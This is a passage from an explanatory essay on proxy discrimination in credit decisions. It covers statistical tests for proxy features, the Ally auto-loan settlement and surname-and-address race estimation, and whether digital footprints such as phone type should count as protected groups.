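With π = 0.2 and $B$ = 4, T is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5, and the college list just reaches it. But the lower confidence bound for 80 people out of 160 is about 44%, so a cautious analyst would flag H only if $B$ were about 3 or less. At $B$ = 19, which Sharma uses in most of the examples, T is 83%, so H falls well below it and is not flagged.

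A lender could instead apply one cut-off, say 95%, to every group. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If a group makes up half of all applicants, the starting odds are even, so a region has to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members to reach the cut-off. If a group makes up 3%, the starting odds are 3 to 97 and the region has to be about 614 times as common among members, so the test would hardly ever find a proxy for a small minority.

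| Group's share of applicants (π) | $B$ needed to reach a fixed 95% | T when $B$ is fixed at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 99% |

Fixing $B$ removes this imbalance, but a flag then means that the feature makes membership much more likely than before, even if membership is still unlikely. For the 3% group, a region can fail the test when 63% of the people in it are not members.

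### Pockets that averages miss

Researchers have often measured the strength of proxies with averages over the whole population, such as correlation or mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another). Weerts and colleagues explain that these averages can hide a strong link. Where same-sex couples cannot marry, nearly all gay applicants are recorded as never married, but so are many straight applicants. The overall association between marital status and sexual orientation therefore looks limited.

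To show the difference, Sharma built artificial features for 10,000 records, 20% of which belonged to the group. In one feature, the share of members rose steadily with the value. Another had a cluster of members in the middle of its range, and a third had a value that only 1% of people shared. In each, the most revealing region had a Bayes factor of 19, so its true share of members was 82.6%.

| Feature | Highest share found | Correlation | Mutual information |
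|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.204 |
| Pocket in the middle | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.098 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.009 |

Correlation misses the pocket almost completely, and mutual information misses the rare value. The comparison slightly favors the new test because Sharma designed two of the features to have the kind of concentration it detects. The estimates also fall below 0.826, so the test would usually miss a feature exactly at the threshold.

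The test also works on real records. Sharma ran it at $B$ = 19 on the Adult data set, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. It flagged "husband" as a proxy for male, "wife" for female, and work in private households for female (94% of the 242 people in that group were female). Among 122 people from China, 97.5% were in the census category for Asians and Pacific Islanders, compared with 1% of people from the United States. "United States" still ranks above "China" by mutual information, because it covers many more people.

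Some of the flags are less convincing. The test flagged the Dominican Republic as a proxy for "other" race, although only 20% of the 103 people from there were in that category. That category made up 0.8% of the data, so its threshold was 13.7%. The threshold for white people was 99.1%, and no value reached it.

### Combinations of inputs

The test checks each feature separately, so it can miss features that reveal group membership in combination. Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants and two features each have a region with a Bayes factor of 10. Being in one of these regions raises the chance of membership to 71%, below the 83% threshold for $B$ = 19, so both features pass. But if the features are independent within each group, someone in both regions has a 96% chance of being a member, and a model that received both features could identify such applicants as members with few errors.

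Sharma acknowledges this and leaves combinations of inputs to tests of approval gaps, which is a large exception in a model with more than a thousand inputs.

An earlier method dealt with all the inputs together. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, trained a model to predict the protected attribute from every other column. If no model can do this well, no decision rule based on those columns can produce a large gap. They scored predictions by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups, which is 50% for guessing. They then showed that an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 or below is possible when the balanced error rate is at most

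$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8},$$

where β is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group. In the college-list example β is 0.6, so the limit is 42.5%. Guessing that every H graduate belongs to group B, and that nobody else does, is wrong for 10% of group A and 60% of group B. The balanced error rate is 35%, so the data fail, as they should given the ratio of 0.67.

The method is strict when approvals are rare. If an employer hires 5% of a group, the limit is 49.4%, so the data must reveal almost nothing about group membership to pass. The result also depends on how good the predictor is, since a weak model may miss a combination that the lender's own model finds.

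Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, showed that a combination of variables can be more closely associated with race than any single variable. They trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, none of which directly measured race. The single variable most closely associated with a community's racial make-up had a squared correlation with it of 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a weighted combination of 58 variables inside the model reached 0.85. Census data on whole communities contain unusually many such associations, so the difference could be smaller for individual loan applicants.

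Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) attempted a similar reconstruction with credit data in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*. They trained models to predict gender from the other fields in 30,000 records from Taiwan. Their best model had an AUC of 0.65, meaning it would rank a random member of one gender above a random member of the other 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Age and marital status were strong signals. Among the financial fields, the credit limit and the latest bill revealed the most about gender. The study's credit models still passed the usual fairness checks, with an adverse impact ratio as high as 0.99.

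Navya and colleagues conclude that the credit models hide structural discrimination. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that some information about gender remains in the data after the gender field is removed. An AUC of 0.65 is modest, and predictions were better when the models included age and marital status, which US lending law also protects. The evidence also doesn't show that the credit model relies on the same information a second model uses to predict gender.

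Logic offers another way to find combinations. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a feature as a proxy if, in some context, knowing its value lets one deduce the protected attribute when the context alone does not. Its example uses a simplified set of German credit records containing no single women who wanted a car loan. In these records, neither "car loan" nor "single" alone reveals gender, but together they imply a man.

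This makes it possible to examine the decision made about one person. A computer looks for a minimal set of facts that guarantees the same outcome for anyone who shares them. For an invented applicant called Yahya, rated a good risk, the set included being single and wanting a car loan, so it could only apply to men. Sonna and Grastien count the decision as biased through a proxy, but they also judge it fair, because a matching set of facts for women, with the same age, savings and loan duration but a different marital status, leads to the same rating. The judgment that it is fair depends on having matched the right men and women.

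The logical definition is also brittle. One single woman with a car loan would invalidate the deduction, and the college list could not qualify on its own because half of H graduates belong to group A.

### Whether the model uses the link

Proxy capacity is a property of the data, so it does not show how a model uses the feature. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, required a proxy both to be associated with the protected attribute and to influence the output.

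They imagined a bank whose applicants live in four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank approves only applicants from the two mostly white zip codes, it is using zip code as a proxy for race. If it approves applicants from one zip code of each kind, perhaps because both are suburbs, its rule doesn't depend on race, though zip code could still reveal race. Sharma's test would give zip code the same result in both cases.

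In a third version, which is harder to detect, the bank approves people from white zip codes who are keen to borrow and people from Black zip codes who are not, knowing that those who are not keen will rarely accept the loan. If half of each group is keen, approval rates are equal and the adverse impact ratio is 1. Datta and colleagues could still find the proxy because their method breaks the model into intermediate calculations, such as "is this a white zip code?", and checks each for association and influence.

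They measured influence by replacing a calculation's result with that of a randomly chosen person and counting how often the decision changed. For the college list, it changed about 27% of the time. The list scored only about 0.05 on their measure of association, a form of mutual information that runs from 0 to 1, so even in this case the test's result depends heavily on the cut-off.

A feature can meet both requirements and still be legitimate to use. Datta and colleagues left a person to decide whether it is, and called that person a "normative judgment oracle". In records of Japanese credit applications, they found that joblessness was associated with gender and influenced a model's decisions, but noted that a lender might justify using it. Yeom and colleagues designed their search to let the analyst exempt one variable on such grounds. In a model of Chicago police risk scores, exempting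 gang membership left only weak proxies for race. In the crime-rate model, exempting any one variable made little difference, because others could replace it.

A court can also reject a link that looks strong in the data. Weerts and colleagues noticed that everyone from Laos in the Adult data belonged to the same racial category, but they doubted that a court would accept country of origin as inseparable from race. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

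### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Lenders usually delete a feature once they decide it reveals too much, but this also removes whatever the feature legitimately predicts. Feldman and colleagues proposed changing the values instead. Suppose men's test scores average 400 and women's average 550. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750, each at the 95th percentile of their own group, would both receive 625. People keep their rank within their group, and the score no longer reveals which group they belong to. However, whoever adjusts the scores has to know each applicant's group, and US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask.

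Sharma's version needs group labels only during training. A second model, the adjuster, takes an applicant's other features, the ones that passed the test, and calculates a correction to add to the flagged feature. Training minimises

$$M^2 + \lambda \times \text{average of } \delta^2,$$

where $M$ is a smooth approximation of the highest group share in any region, δ is each person's correction, and λ sets the penalty for large corrections. A small λ allows bigger changes and hides the group more thoroughly.

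Sharma tested two kinds of adjuster on artificial data, using features whose highest share was between 0.83 and 0.95. A neural network lowered this share to 0.40–0.45, and a set of decision trees lowered it to 0.24–0.28. All the features then passed at $B$ = 19. When the original feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted one kept 68–90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. For weak predictors, the figure ranged from 39% to 137%. This spread is probably noise, because the gains were tiny and each figure came from three runs.

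The real-data trial used 2018 census records from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy because 29% of people without a high-school diploma were in the category "some other race", compared with 11.7% of people overall. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC by about 0.01. At a middle setting of λ, the neural network cut the highest share to 16% and kept about three quarters of education's contribution to AUC. Adding random noise to the education figures did much worse, since enough noise to lower the share to 26% removed nearly all of that contribution.

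Noise does worse because the lending model can't reverse it the way it could, in principle, reverse the adjuster's changes. Suppose an applicant has a credit history of 20 years and the adjuster, working from the other features, subtracts 6. The lending model receives the 14 along with those same features, so it could calculate the 6 and recover the 20. The inputs together therefore contain exactly as much information about group membership after the adjustment as before. The adjuster has moved some of it from a single feature into a combination of features, which the test doesn't check.

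Sharma's experiments don't measure how much of the original a real model would recover, since they report the group share for the adjusted feature alone. A fairer test would use Feldman and colleagues' method to predict group from all the inputs, before and after the adjustment, and would also compare the lending model's approval rates.

Adjusted features could also make refusals difficult to explain. Two people with the same education could receive different education values because their other details differ, and a lender that refused one of them would have to give an accurate reason. Sharma doesn't claim that adjusted features comply with every discrimination law, and notes that the law on using demographic data in development is still unsettled.

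### Who chooses the strength of evidence

The California trial also shows how much the result depends on $B$. Sharma used 19 for the Adult data but 3 for education, citing a convention for when statistical evidence is worth reporting. At 19, the threshold for "some other race" would have been 72%, and education, at 29%, would have passed without any adjustment. The college list also passes at 19 but reaches the threshold at 4. Its squared correlation is about 0.11, and Yeom and colleagues advised against setting the cut-off much above 0.05.

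Sharma would let each lender choose its own cutoff, for example by calculating the Bayes factors of features the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, and using them as reference points. Lenders could also set two cutoffs and sort features into low, medium and high risk. This would make reviews more consistent than case-by-case judgement. But lenders accept credit scores, despite what they reveal about race, because the scores predict repayment. Using them as a reference would extend that compromise to new features that reveal race equally well but may predict very little.

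A lender also has an interest in a high $B$, since it would have to remove or adjust fewer inputs. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, suggests that lawmakers set caps on proxy power over time, as courts and developers learn more about particular variables. Between two equally accurate models, Fagan would prefer the one with less total proxy power, so no one has to choose a cap. That comparison covers the whole model, so it would also count combinations of features that a test of single features misses. Fagan would leave it to plaintiffs to produce the model with less proxy power, provided they can get the data to test it.

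## Estimating race from surname and address: the Ally auto loan case

Sharma's test requires data on which group each person belongs to, as do most of the other methods described so far. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally lack that information, so when regulators investigated the car lender Ally in 2012 and 2013, they estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses. Race, a protected attribute, was "latent" here only in the statistical sense that it was unrecorded. The unlisted feature behind the disparity was a pricing practice that let car dealers raise a customer's interest rate at their discretion.

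### Dealer markups

Ally bought loans from more than 12,000 dealers. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Consent Order* (2013), when a dealer sent in an application, Ally calculated a minimum interest rate, the "buy rate", from the borrower's risk. The dealer could then add up to 2.5 percentage points, or up to 2 points for loans longer than five years and for borrowers in the two lowest credit tiers. Ally paid dealers out of the extra interest, so dealers gained by charging borrowers more.

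The CFPB and the Department of Justice analysed more than 800,000 loans that Ally had bought between April 2011 and March 2012, leaving out loans with subsidised rates. They compared only the markups, which removed any difference in risk that Ally had already priced into the buy rate. They used the gaps in that first year to estimate the harm up to the end of 2013.

| Group | Extra markup compared with similar non-Hispanic white borrowers | Borrowers affected | Average extra interest over the loan |
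|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 0.29 points | 100,000 | Over $300 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 points | 125,000 | Over $200 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.22 points | 10,000 | Over $200 |

The agencies concluded that Ally's markup policy caused these gaps and that no legitimate business need justified the policy. As the law firm Goodwin noted in *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013), the agencies alleged disparate impact, so they did not have to prove that any dealer meant to discriminate.

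In December 2013 Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty, in what the CFPB called the federal government's largest settlement over discrimination in auto loans. Ally also had to refund overcharges for three more years unless it significantly reduced the gaps. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, but said in a statement quoted by Auto Dealer Today that it did not believe there was "measurable discrimination by auto dealers". According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Reach $98 Million Settlement*, Ally began to monitor markups for discrimination only in 2013, after it learned of the CFPB's preliminary findings, and it sanctioned just two dealers, with nothing more than voluntary training.

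### From a surname to a probability

The regulators used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that the statistician Marc Elliott and colleagues had tested on health plan records in 2009. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the steps.

The first step is to look up the surname. A list from the 2000 census gives the racial make-up of 151,671 surnames, each with at least 100 holders. About 73% of people called Smith are non-Hispanic white, for example, and 22% are Black. Next, software matches the address to a small census area, and the analyst works out what share of each racial group's national population lives there. Finally, the analyst multiplies the two figures for each group and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

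$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}, \text{place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black adults and 0.01% of its white adults. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood share gives 0.5 × 0.03% = 0.015% for Black and 0.5 × 0.01% = 0.005% for white. The first is three quarters of the total, so the applicant has a 75% chance of being Black. An analyst who classifies people only at 80% or above would leave this applicant unclassified.

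The second factor is the share of the group that lives in the place, not the group's share of the place's residents. With about 27 million Black and 157 million white adults in the 2010 census, this neighbourhood would have roughly 8,200 Black and 15,700 white residents. Most of its residents are white, but the address still raises the estimated probability that the applicant is Black, because Black people are more common there than in the country as a whole. The surname figure already accounts for the larger white population, so using the neighbourhood's racial make-up as the second factor would count it twice.

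The multiplication is valid only if, within each racial group, people's surnames have nothing to do with where they live. The CFPB's example of a violation is a neighbourhood that attracts Black people called Jones more than it attracts Black people or Joneses in general.

### How accurate the estimates are

Mortgage lenders do record race, so the CFPB could check BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. For Black applicants, the correlation between the BISG probability and reported race was 0.70, compared with 0.40 using surnames alone and 0.58 using addresses alone. The BISG correlation was about 0.8 for Hispanic and Asian applicants, but only 0.06 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

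Adding up the probabilities also overestimated the number of Black applicants by about 20%, probably because BISG uses figures for the whole population, and a larger share of mortgage applicants are white. Nobody can run the same check on car loans, and car buyers may differ from the population in other ways.

An estimate can be fairly accurate for a group and still be badly wrong about individuals. Of the 11,871 applicants who reported that they were Black, 1,466 had less than a 10% estimated probability of being Black.

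### What a cut-off does to the gap

Many analysts use a cut-off to turn the probabilities into definite labels. In the CFPB's mortgage data, an 80% cut-off would label only 39% of the Black applicants as Black and would undercount Hispanic applicants by 25%.

Cut-offs don't miss people at random, so they can bias the estimated gap as well as make it less precise. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a high-income neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a low-income one with 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the first and nobody in the second, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only addresses and uses a 50% cut-off will label everyone in the first neighbourhood A and everyone in the second B, and will report a gap of 100 points.

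Suppose a second lender approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, wherever they live. The real gap in approval rates is 100 points. The same cut-off gives approval rates of 70% for the first neighbourhood and 30% for the second, so the analyst reports a gap of 40 points.

One alternative is to count each borrower as a fraction in each racial group. *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), a critique by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, gives the example of a Ms Smith in Washington, D.C., whose BISG probabilities are 74.7% white and 20.4% African-American. Her loan counts as about three quarters of a white borrower's loan and one fifth of an African-American borrower's. The CFPB added up such fractions to estimate how many minority borrowers Ally had.

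Another alternative is regression, which finds the pair of group approval rates that best explains how approvals vary with the probabilities. The second lender approves 70% of people where 70% belong to A, and 30% where 30% do. Approval rates of 100% for A and zero for B fit this exactly.

| Method | First lender: only neighbourhood matters | Second lender: only group matters |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 points | 100 points |
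| 50% cut-off | 100 points | 40 points |
| Fractional counting | 40 points | 16 points |
| Regression | 250 points (impossible) | 100 points |

Fractional counting works if neighbours from different groups do equally well, and regression works if people from the same group do equally well wherever they live. The cut-off overestimates the gap for one lender and underestimates it for the other. This helps explain why the CFPB warned that cut-offs could shrink an estimated gap, while Chen and colleagues usually found that they widened it.

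Their evidence came from about 17 million mortgage applications, with race estimated from address alone. Cut-offs overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. This was mainly because they counted applicants as Black or Hispanic only in areas where that group was concentrated, and lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often in those areas. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the unclassified share from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Fractional counting understated the gaps, because in most areas white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

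More recent evidence also suggests that fractional counting hides part of the gap. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compared the methods on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The public records include race but not surnames, so the researchers, from the company Stratyfy, drew invented surnames to match each applicant's race and repeated this 10,000 times. The true adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was 86.9%. Fractional counting typically overstated it by 10.6 points, which would put the estimate at about 97%. The true ratio would have prompted a search for a less discriminatory model under the 0.90 threshold that Upstart's monitor used, but the estimate would not have.

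Regression did much better, with a typical error of 2.2 points, once the researchers had adjusted the census figures to match the applicants' incomes, half of which were over $200,000. The test somewhat favours regression, which assumes that surnames have no separate effect on approval, because the surnames were drawn by race alone. In another simulation, living in one area changed everyone's chance of approval, whatever their race. When that effect reached about 30 points, regression became less accurate than the simpler methods.

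### Why some gaps can only be given as a range

A lender's records link addresses to approvals, and the census links addresses to race, but neither links race to approvals. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, showed that in general no method can recover the racial gap in approval rates from these two sources without strong assumptions. They recommend reporting every gap that is consistent with the data.

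The second lender's records show how wide this range can be. Without group labels, they show only that the lender approved 70 of 100 applicants in the first neighbourhood and 30 of 100 in the second. If everyone approved was in group A, the gap would be 100 points. If the lender instead approved all 30 members of group B and 40 of group A in the first neighbourhood, and 30 members of B in the second, group B's approval rate would be 60% and group A's 40%, a gap of −20 points. The records are consistent with both gaps and with others in between.

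The first lender approved everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, so its gap must be exactly 40 points. More generally, the range narrows when surname and address predict race or the lender's decision more accurately. An analyst can also narrow it by adding assumptions, and anyone who doubts the result can then see which assumptions it depends on.

Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious", which seems too strong when independent evidence supports the assumption behind it. Their approach also has a practical drawback for regulators, because a range from −20 to 100 points would not support a settlement, even if the true gap were 100. But if the whole range lies above zero, a lender can't blame the gap on the method's hidden assumptions.

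### The attack on the Ally estimate

The Ally case made BISG a political issue. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, commissioned a study that found significant bias and high error rates in the method, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported in *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* (2014). In 2015 the House Committee on Financial Services published a staff report with "Junk Science" in its title.

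BISG has overstated known gaps in some research, but Chen and colleagues attribute most of that overstatement to probability cut-offs. For Ally, the CFPB put the probabilities directly into its models instead of using a cut-off, so this criticism doesn't apply to the 0.29-point estimate.

A better objection is that the estimate may partly reflect where borrowers live rather than their race. Fisher and colleagues note that Yan Zhang had earlier assumed the CFPB used a regression like theirs. If so, the estimate depends on dealers treating people of the same race alike wherever they live. Fisher and colleagues describe a simulation by Richard Pace that tested this kind of assumption. Regression measured the gap correctly when lenders added a fee because of race, but the result was materially biased when they based the fee on the neighbourhood's median income. If dealers in mostly Black areas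 charged all their customers higher markups, Black borrowers would still pay more on average, but the regression could overstate the racial gap, which might be smaller than 0.29 points. The CFPB's published findings include no check for this.

The trade magazine F&I and Showroom published a complaint that the public still didn't know whether the CFPB had allowed for legitimate factors that affect rates. The CFPB said it had considered Ally's explanations and found inadequate evidence that they reflected business needs, but it did not list those explanations. An outsider therefore can't judge whether a factor such as a competing loan offer might explain some of the markups.

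In May 2018 Congress passed, and the president signed, a resolution that nullified the CFPB's 2013 bulletin on indirect auto lending. The bulletin had warned lenders that the bureau would hold them accountable for discriminatory dealer pricing. The resolution did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, outlaw BISG, or undo the settlement. The settlement's administrator mailed borrowers $80 million plus interest, according to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*.

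### Estimating groups without census data

BISG depends on outside data that connect names and places to race. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) instead estimates hidden groups from the data set's own features. It uses latent class analysis, which treats the population as a mixture of a few groups, each with its own typical pattern of features.

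The computer starts with guessed values, for instance two groups of equal size, with 60% of the first and 20% of the second renting their homes. A renter then has a 75% chance of belonging to the first group, by the same arithmetic as in the surname example. The computer calculates these probabilities for everyone, usually from several features, and uses them to revise its estimates of each group's size and how common each feature is within it. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

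These probabilities then replace recorded race in the prediction model. Lin and Booth subtract the part of each feature that the estimated groups predict, and train the model on what is left. For yes-or-no outcomes, they also penalise the model if its predictions still vary with the estimated groups. They report that, in tests that included the Adult census data and records of criminal defendants, this substantially reduced group disparities with a modest loss of accuracy.

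Nothing ties the estimated groups to race. The strongest pattern in a set of loan applications might separate homeowners from renters or young people from old, and a model adjusted for it might not reduce a racial gap. One of Lin and Booth's ways of choosing a grouping tries candidate features one at a time and can prefer the grouping with the smallest difference in outcomes, so it could choose a grouping precisely because it has nothing to do with discrimination. The estimated groups may be useful for training a model when no better information exists, but a regulator couldn't use them to show that Black borrowers paid more without first checking them against recorded race.

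### Whether to estimate race at all

One objection to estimating race is that it violates the privacy of people who never stated theirs or chose not to. Kallus and colleagues mention that some patients withhold their race from health plans because they fear discrimination, and estimating it from their surnames overrides that choice. A lender that can estimate race to test itself for discrimination could also use the estimates in its lending decisions, which is illegal.

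Without recorded or estimated race, nobody can measure a racial gap. The Ally case supports this. A markup 0.29 percentage points higher costs a borrower a few hundred dollars over several years, and the borrower can't know what other customers paid. Each dealer sees only its own sales. Finding the pattern requires comparing many thousands of loans by race, which Ally had not done.

The reply seems stronger than the objection when the aim is to measure an average gap. An analyst can calculate the probabilities separately from the staff who make loans, without adding a racial label to anyone's file. Chen and colleagues also point to work on checking for disparities while group membership stays encrypted. Compensation is harder to defend on these grounds. An analyst calculating an average can give a borrower with a 75% chance of being Black a weight of 0.75, but someone distributing compensation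 has to decide whether to pay that borrower.

Asking people directly would respect their choice and avoid most of these errors, though those who answer may differ from those who decline. Asking would matter most for groups that BISG can hardly detect. The Ally order gives no estimate for American Indian borrowers, and surnames and addresses could not have produced a reliable one, since the correlation was only 0.06.

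## Phone type and email provider: groups that no law names

Analysts can estimate race from surnames and addresses because a census has counted people by race. Lenders can also sort customers by features that no census counts, such as owning an Android phone or shopping after midnight. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied a German company that sorted customers this way. It sold furniture online and shipped it before customers paid, so each order was in effect a small loan.

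### Ten traces of a furniture order

The data covered 270,399 orders between October 2015 and December 2016, worth about €320 on average. Customers had 14 days to pay. If they ignored three reminders, the company passed the debt to a collection agency, and the economists counted this as a default.

The company had a credit bureau score for 94% of the orders. It also recorded ten details that any website can collect without asking a question. Six were the device, its operating system, the email provider, the time of the order, how the customer reached the site, and whether their settings blocked tracking. The other four were whether the email address contained the customer's name, whether it contained a number, whether the customer mistyped it, and whether they entered their name or address without capital letters. Berg and colleagues call these details a digital footprint.

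Among customers with a credit score, 0.94% defaulted. The rate varied widely with the footprint.

| Feature | Lower default rate | Higher default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | iOS (Apple): 1.07% | Android: 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online: 0.51% | Yahoo: 1.96% |
| Time of order | Evening: 0.85% | Midnight to 6 a.m.: 1.97% |
| Name and address | With capitals: 0.84% | Lower case only: 2.14% |
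| Email address | Typed correctly: 0.88% | Mistyped: 5.09% |

The gap in default rates between iOS and Android users is as large as the gap between a median credit score and one at the 80th percentile, but these figures include tablets as well as phones. Among phones alone, with the other traces held constant, the odds of default were about 1.4 times as high on Android as on an iPhone, compared with 1.7 times in the raw figures.

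A model that used only the ten traces predicted default with an AUC of 69.6%, where guessing would score 50%. The credit bureau score alone reached 68.3%, and the two together reached 73.6%. Combining them helps because the traces and the score are almost unrelated. In Berg and colleagues' 2018 working paper, Mac users with a T-Online address defaulted 0.36% of the time, and Android users with a Yahoo address defaulted 4.30% of the time.

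### Who gained and who lost credit

The company began using the footprint on 19 October 2015. From then on, it refused invoice payment to customers whose predicted default rate was above 10%. It introduced the credit score for most small orders on the same day, so nobody can separate the effect of the footprint from that of the score. It had already been using the score for orders above about €1,100 and for customers whom a basic credit check did not recognise.

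In this second set of orders, the share of customers who could pay by invoice hardly changed, from 39.0% to 40.1%, but the company was accepting different people, and defaults fell from 3.6% to 2.3%. Offers to customers with low credit scores fell from 31.6% to 27.5%, while offers to those with medium scores rose from 85.2% to 87.7%. Within each range, whether someone was offered credit could depend on how good their footprint was. The company made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, but the economists found no similar drop in defaults a year later.

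Before the change, the company judged customers without a credit score by an "address score", the average creditworthiness of the area where they lived. It accepted about 10% of these customers both before and after, and their default rate fell from 11.7% to 6.4%. Berg and colleagues regard the new method as less discriminatory because it doesn't rely solely on where people live. Whether they are right depends on what a person's phone or email provider indicates.

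### Income, age or a group of its own

The economists think the phone partly indicates income. They cite earlier research in which owning an iOS device was one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. T-Online gives email addresses only to people who buy its internet packages, and its customers tend to be well off. If the phone indicated only income, the main concern would be accuracy, because lenders may generally ask about income. A well-paid Android user would look riskier than they are, and asking about their income would correct the mistake. The study has no income data, so it can't show whether the phone still predicts default among people who earn the same.

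There is less evidence that the footprint is a proxy for a listed trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association with age was 0.12 for device type and 0.10 for operating system. The economists concluded that the footprint was not simply a proxy for age or gender. In the working paper, most of the model's weights barely changed after the economists added age, region and month. The weight on T-Online, whose customers are older as well as richer, shrank by about a quarter, so under the Federal Reserve's definition T-Online is not solely a proxy for age.

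The economists report no comparison by ethnic origin, which EU law does protect in the sale of goods. A weak average association could also hide a strong one in a small subgroup, as it did in Sharma's artificial data. In their VoxEU summary, *Digital footprints and credit scoring*, the economists acknowledge that footprints might stand in for race, gender or national origin.

Suppose complete data showed that phone type was unrelated to every trait the law lists. The company would still be treating Android users worse than iPhone users, even though more than 98% of the Android users in the study paid. Android users would then be a group of their own rather than a proxy for a protected one.

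### Groups that people cannot see or leave

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) argues that anti-discrimination law should cover such groups. Some of Wachter's "algorithmic groups" are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others have no description in ordinary language because a model formed them from mouse movements, pixels or web traffic. Android users are easy to describe, unlike customers whose ten traces add up to a predicted default rate above 10%.

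The law discourages judging people by traits such as age or race because people can't change those traits. Wachter gives five reasons for thinking people have just as little control over the groups that algorithms put them in.

| Source of "artificial immutability" | Example |
|---|---|
| Opacity | An applicant can't find out which group they are in or what defines it |
| Vagueness | A bank says that online behaviour matters, but not which behaviour is good |
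| Instability | A model keeps learning, so its criteria change before anyone can plan around them |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | Software in a job interview tracks eye movements |
| Lack of a social concept | A group consists of people who click in a certain pattern |

Disclosure would solve only part of the problem, because learning that software tracks your eyes doesn't help you control how they move. Wachter therefore wants criteria that are stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and linked to the decision by evidence or at least by intuition.

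The theory fits phones less well than eye movements, because people know which phone they have and can replace it if they can afford to. But as Berg and colleagues discuss, if customers learn that numbers in an email address count against them, those who intend not to pay can open a new account, and the feature stops predicting anything. A criterion that anyone can easily meet is therefore of little use to a lender. Features that are expensive to change, such as the phone, stay useful for longer, but they also favour people with money.

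Payment history largely avoids this dilemma, because people have to pay their bills to get the record of someone who does. Berg and colleagues similarly note that managing a credit score takes prudent financial behaviour, whereas managing a digital footprint could affect how people live online every day.

### Why protected lists are short

Any predictor a lender uses divides customers into groups. The ten traces, alone or combined, define more than a million groups, although many of them are empty. If the law required equal approval rates for every group, the lender couldn't use any of the traces. The same is true of income, debt and missed payments. Someone has to decide which groups matter, and legislatures have done so by listing them.

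Employers, landlords, schools and banks all excluded the same people because of traits that discrimination law now lists, so each refusal made the others worse. Android users have no such history, and someone who can't buy a sofa on credit from one shop can pay in advance or try another. A model also doesn't believe that Android users are worth less than other people.

There are practical reasons too. Claimants have to show who belongs to a group and who received better treatment, which is hard when the group has no name and may change next month. Companies need to know in advance what to test for. Banning the use of digital footprints would also hurt some of the people critics want to help, such as customers with a good footprint but no credit history.

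Wachter concedes much of this. Algorithmic groups typically fail the usual tests for protection, which concern immutability, relevance to the decision, historical oppression and social recognition. The EU's Court of Justice has held that obesity and sickness are not protected grounds in themselves. It also declined to recognise a combined category of age and sexual orientation when the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone. Since the court has refused to add these more familiar groups, it is unlikely to add people with Yahoo addresses.

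The historical argument is weaker if many companies use the same features, because a person who gets a low score from one company's model might then get low scores from many others. Berg and colleagues list Klarna, a payment company that served 90,000 merchants and 60 million customers, among the firms known to use digital footprints. The car insurer Admiral admitted in 2018 that it charged Hotmail users more.

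Putting people in a new category can also change them over time, an idea that Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* takes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. For example, a lender that labels someone "subprime" charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. But Swisher proposes a legal limit only on how much a model's categories may reveal about protected traits. It would not cover Android users unless their phone type revealed one of those traits.

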